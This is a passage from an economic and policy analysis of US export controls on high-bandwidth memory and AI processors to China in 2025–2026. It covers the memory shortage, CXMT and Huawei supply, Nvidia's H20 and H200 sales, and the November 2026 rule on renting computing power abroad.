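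The cloud companies' bills have risen despite their contracts. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend 98% more on capital projects in 2026 than in 2025, and 50% more again in 2027. Memory's share of that spending would rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If their 2025 spending is set at 100, their spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from about 105 in 2026 to 95 in 2027.

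Chip designers can also use less memory per processor. Nvidia is reportedly considering 8-layer HBM stacks instead of 12-layer ones for its planned Rubin Ultra processor. Each processor would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM chips would be enough for 50% more processors.

### The HBM control on China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM on the grounds that advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. BIS listed military uses, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and help for non-experts developing weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of such models. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, so the control depends on the foreign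 direct product rule. The control exempts HBM packaged with a processor, so any H200 that Nvidia may sell to China still comes with its memory.

Chinese chipmakers stored an uncertain amount of HBM before the deadline, but by 2026 it was not enough to meet their needs. Three people familiar with the market told Reuters that the chipmakers had turned increasingly to the grey market, where HBM costs several times what buyers outside China pay (The Standard, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*).

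That price gap helps separate the effect of the control from that of the shortage. Buyers everywhere face the shortage, so it cannot explain why Chinese firms pay several times more than others. The gap mostly reflects the control, including the cost and risk of evading it. The shortage makes evasion more expensive, because smugglers now have to outbid companies that want every stack they can get.

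The shortage also protects HBM makers from the cost of losing Chinese customers, as the simple market model predicts. Samsung's DRAM revenue, which includes HBM, rose 19.4% in the third quarter of 2026 to $72.8 billion. Ordinary server DRAM, which the HBM control does not cover, is a more direct test of this. When Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for it in the fourth quarter, North American companies bought most of the freed supply. Manufacturers could replace Chinese customers within weeks, at least while other buyers were waiting.

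### What CXMT can supply

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the country's best hope of replacing foreign HBM. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, which accounted for most HBM revenue in mid-2026. Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon have been testing it. If the tests succeed, both could use it in commercial products in 2027, when CXMT plans to expand production.

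CXMT's HBM3E is still expensive and hard to make. Only about 20% to 30% of the chips are usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to two people quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. At those rates, CXMT must start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK hynix for each usable one. One of the two people said the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* cites estimates that CXMT is three to five years behind the leaders, which have moved on to HBM4. No Chinese company was producing HBM in volume in late November, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*.

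### Does HBM limit Huawei's output?

Huawei says its Ascend 950 processors use two HBM designs of its own, but it has not said who makes them or where. The prices it charges suggest that memory is scarce.

| Huawei product | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Over 110,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Over 80,000 yuan |
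| Ascend 950DT | Not given | Over 250,000 yuan, up 20% to 50% in two months |

Cambricon and two smaller rivals have also raised their prices. Reuters' sources attributed the increases to memory costs, and those close to CXMT said Chinese chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to increase output. CXMT's decision to start production with such poor yields is further evidence of a shortage, because it would make little sense if its customers could easily buy HBM elsewhere. However, strong demand would push prices up even if memory were plentiful, because American controls have removed much of the competition from Nvidia.

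The shortage has not stopped growth altogether. Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller rivals, doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 processors, partly by diverting some it had meant to use itself. The shortage of HBM probably limits Huawei's output, but so do SMIC's low yields, and the evidence does not show which matters more.

### The Korean factories in China

Samsung makes NAND in Xian, and SK hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, the Biden administration exempted these plants and TSMC's factory in Nanjing. The Commerce Department ended the exemption in August 2025, effective the following year, calling it a loophole. It said it would license the companies to keep their plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. Liu, in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*,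 cites Bernstein figures showing that the Korean plants make 15% of the world's NAND and 10% of its DRAM.

A memory factory needs constant maintenance and adjustment. Sanjeev Rana, an analyst at the broker CLSA, said that applying for a licence for each step would be cumbersome and that delays could disrupt production and raise prices. The simple market model gives a rough idea of the most extreme case, in which the plants stop completely. For losses this large it is better to use the exact form of the formula, with constant elasticities:

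1 + p = (1 − σ)<sup>−1/(ε+η)</sup>

As before, p is the price rise, σ the share of supply lost, and ε and η the elasticities of supply and demand.

| Assumption | DRAM (σ = 0.10) | NAND (σ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Other factories can add a little output (ε = 0.2, η = 0.3) | +23% | +38% |
| Other factories are already full (ε = 0, η = 0.3) | +42% | +72% |
| Several years later (ε = 1, η = 1) | +5% | +8% |

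The middle row fits 2026 best, since manufacturers had little spare capacity. In that case, a stoppage would have raised DRAM prices by about as much as the market's ordinary rise in the third quarter. Buyers without contracts would have paid even more. The elasticities are illustrative, and the estimate leaves out panic buying, which would have made the rise steeper.

Much of this cost would have fallen on American companies. If memory is 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending, even the smaller price rises in the first row would have made the same purchases 11% to 18% more expensive. HBM would probably have become scarcer too, because Samsung and SK hynix would have had a reason to move some of their remaining lines back to ordinary DRAM.

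### Annual licences replace the permission

The plants kept running, but Samsung and SK hynix must now apply every year to install American machines in China. In December 2025 the Commerce Department issued SK hynix a licence for Dalian that covered 2026 and limited how much equipment the company could bring in. As of October 2026, the department had not issued a licence for additional equipment in 2027, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*.

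Both companies are nevertheless modernising their Chinese plants. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that they are raising equipment spending there through 2027. NAND makers increase storage by stacking more layers of memory cells on each chip. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* reports that Samsung is converting its Xian plant from about 200 layers to 286. It aims to process 5,000 wafers a month at 286 layers in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027. SK hynix wants to move its Dalian plant from 192 layers to at least 240.

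Samsung says it is following American rules and not expanding capacity. But moving from 200 layers to 286 can increase the data stored on each wafer by up to about 43%, so an upgrade can raise supply as an expansion would. The Commerce Department had said it would allow neither upgrades nor expansions, and Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment the department had licensed. If it has licensed most of the equipment, the controls are looser in practice than it said they would be.

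### What the shortage did for Chinese memory makers

High prices have brought CXMT money that Chinese subsidies did not have to provide. Counterpoint Research's figures for the DRAM market and CXMT's share of it imply that the company's DRAM revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That estimate uses a latest share of 10%, but Asianet Newsable gives 7%, which would make the growth eight- or ninefold. CXMT also raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed in Shanghai in July.

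CXMT's profits from the DRAM shortage give it more resources to move into HBM, Wang (2026) reports in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*. CXMT is also winning the kind of customer that used to buy from the Korean companies. Tencent and ByteDance have ordered its server memory after testing it, a source told Liu (2026) in *Can China's memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving*.

American controls probably caused only a small part of this windfall, because AI demand raised DRAM prices everywhere. Their effect is clearer in HBM, where the ban has left CXMT with buyers who will pay more for an inferior product. But record DRAM prices also make HBM expensive for CXMT to pursue. With HBM yields of 20% to 30%, it wastes many chips on lines that could be making ordinary DRAM, which sells easily.

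The rules for the Korean plants helped a Chinese competitor more directly. YMTC, the NAND maker on the US Entity List, held 38.5% of the Chinese market in the second quarter of 2026 and ranked third in the world. Samsung and SK hynix lost market share in China, partly because licensing problems had limited how much they could re-equip their factories there. Troy Stangarone of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology had predicted this in 2025, when the exemption ended.

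The forecasts for 2028 matter for the HBM control because DRAM prices might be falling that year, which would give foreign HBM makers more reason to want Chinese customers back. China would need those makers less, because CXMT would by then have completed its first year of larger HBM production.

### Did the shortage weaken the controls?

The HBM control has remained effective so far, and the shortage has strengthened it by making evasion more expensive and giving HBM makers other buyers. But the control may weaken sooner than it would have without the shortage, because of CXMT's earnings. CXMT's yields in 2027 will be a better guide to this than its profits. The August 2025 decision did less to achieve its apparent aim. It slowed the modernisation of Korean plants in China, but Chinese customers could buy more from YMTC instead.

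The direct harm from the HBM control fell mainly on Chinese chipmakers and their customers. BIS had said that it designed its controls to avoid "significantly impacting global commercial supply chains", and the HBM restriction probably eased the shortage elsewhere by removing some buyers. The end of the Korean exemption did more damage outside China. Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, wanted to install more machines in a partly empty building in Dalian and had made a new American factory conditional on permission to do so. On 4 December 2026 New York officials said that the company had dropped plans for a $45 billion complex there, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*. The additional licences had still not arrived, and a slowdown in the NAND market also contributed to the decision.

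The shortage did not lead Washington to loosen the HBM control. The annual licences were not a response to high prices either, since the Commerce Department had promised licences when it ended the exemption. The shortage did put pressure on the rule covering the Korean factories, whereas the simple market model predicts such pressure in a glut. Solidigm asked for relief because high prices made it worthwhile to fill the empty space in Dalian. A shortage therefore makes it easier to keep a ban on chip sales but harder to keep one on chipmaking equipment.

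## US sales of H20 and H200 chips to China

The US government loosened its restrictions on selling AI processors to China twice between July 2025 and January 2026, while memory was growing scarce. It did so even though a ban on chip sales should be easy to keep in a shortage, when an exporter can replace its Chinese customers. Few of the processors reached China, because the Chinese government then restricted imports. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

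### The H20 and a rule without notice

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The Biden administration had allowed such sales. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, all made before the notice. The company could not ship another $2.5 billion worth and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy.

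Nvidia's total revenue still grew 69% from the year before. The H20 was made for the banned market, which is the exception that the simple market model allows for. NVIDIA (2025) told investors on its earnings call that the H20 had no market outside China and that the government had given no grace period for selling off the inventory.

Washington began to issue licences in July. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported late that month that no regulation had followed and that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter. In the next quarter Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s, out of total revenue of $57 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

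The US licence requirement blocked H20 sales to China for about three months, but sales did not recover when the US issued licences, because by then Beijing opposed them. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* describes how Chinese officials discouraged the country's largest technology companies from using the H20 and in some cases banned it.

### The decision on the H200

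On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and chips from the newer Blackwell generation could still not be sold there. The decision followed trade talks with China and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

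The US government also raised its share to 25%, which it collects through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. Chips sent to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Each H200 bound for China therefore has to enter the United States first, where Nvidia pays the tariff and an independent laboratory tests samples from the shipment.

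The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. Applicants must confirm that the chips are not for military use and must list any customers in China or six other countries who will use them remotely.

### How the January 2026 rule depends on US supply

Three further conditions concern the chip market. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must provide evidence that:

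- The exports will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- Production for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- China and Macau will receive no more than half the processing performance that US users have received from the same model.

If the 50% limit applied to a single year's shipments, a shortage would reach China in exact proportion. US shipments of 1,000,000 chips would allow 500,000 for China, and a fall to 600,000 would cut the ceiling to 300,000. But BIS counts from the model's first US sale to the date of the application, so the ceiling can only rise. Suppose that US users already have 1,000,000 chips when the year begins:

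| | Normal year | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| New US shipments | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Ceiling for China if only that year counted | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Ceiling for China under the BIS rule | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |

A 40% fall in new shipments lowers the actual ceiling on sales to China by only 20%. The effect is even weaker for the H200 because most buyers have moved on to newer chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the ceiling at between 787,000 and 1 million chips. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s for US users, they would have raised the ceiling by only 11,500.

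The conditions on delays and foundry capacity respond to a shortage much more strongly than a percentage limit does, because an exporter cannot truthfully certify a sale to China that would delay even one US order. Read strictly, the rule would stop sales to China in a shortage and allow them, up to the ceiling, in a glut. Nvidia would regain its Chinese customers when it most needed them, and Chinese buyers would have the least secure supply of anyone.

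### Could Nvidia certify this, and could BIS check?

BIS did not explain how to judge whether a sale diverts supply. The Institute for Progress proposed separate tests for chips in stock and for new production.

The think tank found only weak public evidence that exporting chips already in stock would deprive US customers of them. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, when few customers were buying them. Its Chinese customers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on US online markets, so some US companies might have bought them at the Chinese price. One such buyer would be enough to show diversion under the think tank's test, but only Nvidia and its customers know what discounts they have agreed.

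The evidence that new H200 production took capacity from other chips was much stronger. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times its capacity. All three HBM makers had sold their output for 2026. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly paused H200 production while it waited for Beijing's approval and moved the capacity to its newest processors, Vera Rubin. If that report is right, H200 production had been using capacity that could make Vera Rubin processors.

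The H200 uses the same type of HBM stack as the Blackwell B200. The Institute for Progress calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China would delay about 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is more powerful, the lost processing performance would be 1.7 times what China gained. This assumes that HBM makers cannot increase output, which was close to true in 2026. About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and if the delayed B200s had followed that pattern, the US loss would be about 1.3 times China's gain.

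Nvidia can easily certify its own shipment totals. Certifying the promise about foundry capacity is harder, because it depends on what TSMC and the memory makers would otherwise have produced. Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia was "going to be short" of meeting customer demand, which is difficult to reconcile with a certificate that new H200s would delay no US order. By October Nvidia had committed to $390 billion of future supplies, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia could argue that these contracts leave it enough memory for everyone, but it probably would not have signed them if it expected memory to be plentiful.

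BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the certificates by any method it considers appropriate. It can check export totals against shipment records and ask US customers whether their orders are late. The laboratory tests don't help with these checks because they cover only the chips' performance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Faster reviews leave less time for checking, though this does not show that any certificate was false.

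### How Beijing kept most of the chips out

Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by January. The US government granted a licence for a small quantity in February and had cleared about ten Chinese companies by May, but none of them had received any chips by then. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee on 14 July, "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far."

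The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a split in China between those who wanted to buy the best available processors to speed up AI development and those who put technological independence first. Regulators looked for a compromise. In December 2025 they asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered requiring buyers to purchase Chinese processors too, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By July 2026 officials were telling companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000.

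In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On the mainland, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $112,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server, compared with the $27,000 Nvidia had reportedly charged. US licensing cannot explain the whole gap, because Washington had approved sales to the largest buyers. Much of it was due to the Chinese government's own policy.

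On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang, the company's strongest advocate of sales to China, had resigned five days earlier, and BIS had issued its rule on renting chips abroad the day before. Either event, or the unsold stock in Hong Kong, may have influenced the decision.

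### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese chipmakers need customers. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that selling advanced chips would discourage Huawei and its rivals from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Huang had long argued that US controls encouraged Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the Chinese market. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA platform also have a reason to keep buying its chips. Kress said in August 2025 that every licensed sale "will benefit the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2025). Sales can also fund research. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia spent $4 billion on research and development, less than its revenue from the H20.

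Opponents reply that the chips would help China far more than the sales would help the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called the chips "the one thing holding China back in AI". A Council on Foreign Relations analysis argues that allowing H200 sales effectively ends the US policy of keeping as large a lead as possible over China. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) adds that Beijing will use procurement mandates to guarantee demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does.

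Supporters and opponents of the sales disagree mainly about what limits Chinese chipmakers. If they lack customers, imports from Nvidia slow them down. If they lack factory capacity, they sell everything they can make, and each imported chip adds to China's total. Limited capacity fits 2026 better, because HBM shortages and SMIC's low yields hold back output. Over a longer period customers could matter more, since companies build factories according to the sales they expect.

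The argument that Nvidia needs sales to China to fund its research was also weaker by late 2026 than in 2025. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), nearly twelve times its Hopper sales to China. It could afford its research without those sales, though that might change in a slump.

China's import restrictions partly support Sacks's argument. Chinese officials would have little reason to restrict imports unless they thought foreign chips harmed domestic producers. But the US cannot keep China dependent on American chips if Beijing does not let Chinese companies buy them.

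Another objection is that both sides overrate the chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms increasingly make up for scarce hardware, citing the competitive models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But it accepts that controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

### How much compute China would gain

The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Forecasts of its effect on China depend mostly on how many chips Nvidia sells. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important question was whether sales would total a few hundred thousand chips or several million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) gives an estimate for the January rule.

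| Sales to China | Estimated result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | US gains 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026 | Institute for Progress |
| H200s without limit | US lead falls to between 1.2 and 6.7 times | Institute for Progress |
| Just under 1 million H200s | More than twice China's 2026 output of comparable chips | Institute for Security and Technology |
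| Up to 1 million H200s | About four times China's 2026 output, measured by computing power | Institute for Progress |

The ranges are wide partly because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot do. If US developers learn to use this feature widely, their lead will be larger.

Actual sales were far below these scenarios. If all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's Hopper sales in the quarter to October came from H200s at $27,000 each, Chinese customers bought about 89,000. By the Institute for Progress's figures, those chips would still provide about a third as much computing power as China could produce domestically in 2026. The true number of H200s sold is uncertain because Nvidia did not report them separately from other Hopper products.

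### Did the reversals push buyers towards Chinese chips?

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025 because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, so the falling share is weak evidence about Chinese buyers. The collapse of H20 sales after April 2025 is better evidence, because sales stayed low after the US government eased its restrictions. But the collapse also reflects the Chinese government's instructions, not only customers' choices.

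Some Chinese analysts expect Nvidia's latest halt to speed up the move to domestic chips. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that a long halt could have that effect and that companies planning to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans.

Chinese companies still seem to want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent recently ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US controls, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Prices for H200 servers in mainland China tripled. Chinese chipmakers were already struggling to meet demand, so the American reversals could not have added much to their sales in 2026. The reversals probably did more to strengthen the case for self-reliance in Beijing, which can keep foreign chips out even when companies want them.

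### What the rules achieved, and at whose expense

Chinese companies received few H200s, only partly because of US policy. While Beijing was holding back imports, lifting every US restriction on the H200 would probably have added little to Chinese compute. The ban on Blackwell chips may have had more effect. In October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of an H200 server.

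The April 2025 licence requirement cost Nvidia billions of dollars and cut Chinese developers off from chips they wanted. The looser rule of January 2026 may also have hurt US buyers. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026. By the Institute for Progress's ratio, their memory would have been enough for almost 190,000 B200s, which US cloud companies were waiting to buy. Many H200s then sat in Hong Kong. Chatham House calls US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says the changes make planning difficult for supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

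Washington relaxed the H20 requirement within four months and the H200 ban after three years. A shortage did not cause either change. But the H200 decision followed trade negotiations in which China had threatened to withhold rare earths, so it may have been a delayed response to that shock. Huang's lobbying and the government's 25% share could also explain it. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

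## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on them in data centres outside China. The Institute for Progress forecast that rented chips abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for many of these rentals. The same rule narrowed the checks that let foreign factories make chips for Chinese designers without a licence, and within days newspapers reported delays to phone chips.

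### How renting became a way round the controls

A company that rents computing power sends its data and instructions to a data centre over the internet and gets the results back, while the chips stay where they are. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power this way was not subject to US export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

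In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to advanced chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Chinese company could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but the rule did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought the same chips and rented them to the Chinese one. According to an analysis in National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were afterwards regularly among the ten largest importers of US AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but much of the demand came from data centres that served Chinese customers remotely.

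The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It required a licence to send top-tier AI chips to any country (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025) and sorted countries into tiers with different limits. But a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, or about 1,700 advanced GPUs, without a licence. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

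Chip companies and allied governments protested. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it promised a replacement but gave few details. It also advised exporters to look closely at data centres larger than 10 megawatts. BIS issued more guidance on 31 May 2026, but when the new rule came out, the law on renting was still less settled than the law on shipments, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

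BIS announced the new rule on 15 November 2026, filed it the next day and brought it into force on 19 November. In its press release (BIS, 2026), BIS said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### The licence requirement for data centres

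A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to these customers' combined total, so ten Chinese companies renting 80 H100s each from the same data centre would exceed it.

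National Law Review converts the limit into hardware, using 15,832 TPP for an H100:

| Processor | TPP each | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At 16 bits per number, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. Running constantly at its theoretical peak, a cluster of that size would take 154 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. At 40% of peak, a more realistic rate, it would take more than a year. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips under the limit for small and medium-sized models, but would find it hard to train the largest ones.

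BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share work so that they operate as one. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the licence requirement by putting 700 H100s in each of five connected buildings. A Chinese company can still rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators, or 3,500 in total, without any operator needing a licence. Those chips would be useful for answering users' questions, since each question needs only a few, but much less useful for training a single large model, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly.

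#### Customers behind customers

The rule also counts computing power that reaches a Chinese company through someone else. A start-up headquartered in Singapore that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shanghai brings the data centre over the limit. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is in a restricted country.

BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's records of who its customers are, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This check is broader than the suspended affiliates rule, which covers only ownership of 50% or more. American exporters to data centres therefore have to investigate ownership again, even though that rule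 is paused.

#### Chips that have already arrived

The licence requirement continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, whoever holds the chips needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original import. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

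Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way could go ahead if they arrived within 30 days.

BIS reviews applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial that still applies to most direct sales to China. The amount of computing power the rule removes will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and BIS has not committed to a number.

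#### The exemption for recommendation systems

Data centres do not need a licence to supply computing power that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content on sites such as online shops and social networks. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may not generate new text, images or software. The exemption could help ByteDance, whose TikTok relies heavily on recommendations.

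Chips that run a recommendation system can also train a chatbot, so someone has to check what the customer is doing with them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also notes that a passage in the rule's introduction appears to give operators of recommendation systems only 90 days before they too need a licence, which would contradict the exemption. Katten advises companies to confirm with BIS that the exemption is available before relying on it.

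### New licences for five countries, and the position of the UAE

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to non-American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS cites an unacceptable risk of diversion, meaning that buyers might pass the chips on to prohibited users. The commerce secretary can add more countries. BIS will weigh a country's own export controls and its cooperation with US enforcement when it considers an application, so these governments have a reason to adopt rules like the American ones.

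Recipients headquartered in the United States do not need this licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, their parent companies, and the number, TPP and final destination of the chips. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia much as before, while its Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence for the same chips. Both need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the limit, because that part of the rule has no exception for American operators.

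Lawyers' accounts differ on whether the rule adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a new one, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. BIS's summary and the other law firms' accounts name only the five countries. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, reported in the summer of 2026 that Washington had upgraded the UAE's status under its export rules. The rule may preserve a licence requirement for AI chips that the upgrade would otherwise have ended, which would make the requirement new only in form. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Exporters to the UAE should assume they need a licence unless every party is on the preapproved list.

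### Narrower checks for chip factories and packagers

A Chinese company can also design its own AI processor and pay TSMC or Samsung to make it. US rules already forbade this for processors above the performance limits, but the manufacturer cannot always tell whether several modest chips will later be packaged together to make a powerful processor.

BIS addressed this problem in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, set out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories have since had to presume that a logic chip of 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre processor. They could overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the designer, or if the factory or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip was too small to be one. A chip with no HBM and fewer than 30 billion transistors,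 compared with 80 billion in the H100, could pass this test.

Under the November 2026 rule, chip designers can no longer rely on confirmations from factories and packagers if they or their ultimate parents are in certain countries, including China and the five countries that now need licences. Generally, either BIS must accept these designers individually as "approved" or the factory needs a licence. A designer can also count as "authorized", but only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or one of two groups of mostly allied countries. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers without approved status will face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

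This part of the rule affects many products unrelated to data centres. Processors for modern phones are made on 3- to 5-nanometre lines, and chips for televisions and cars often use 16 or 14 nanometres, a generation about ten years old. A Chinese phone maker that orders a small processor from TSMC must now overcome the same presumption as a company ordering an AI accelerator.

### Paused shipments and falling shares

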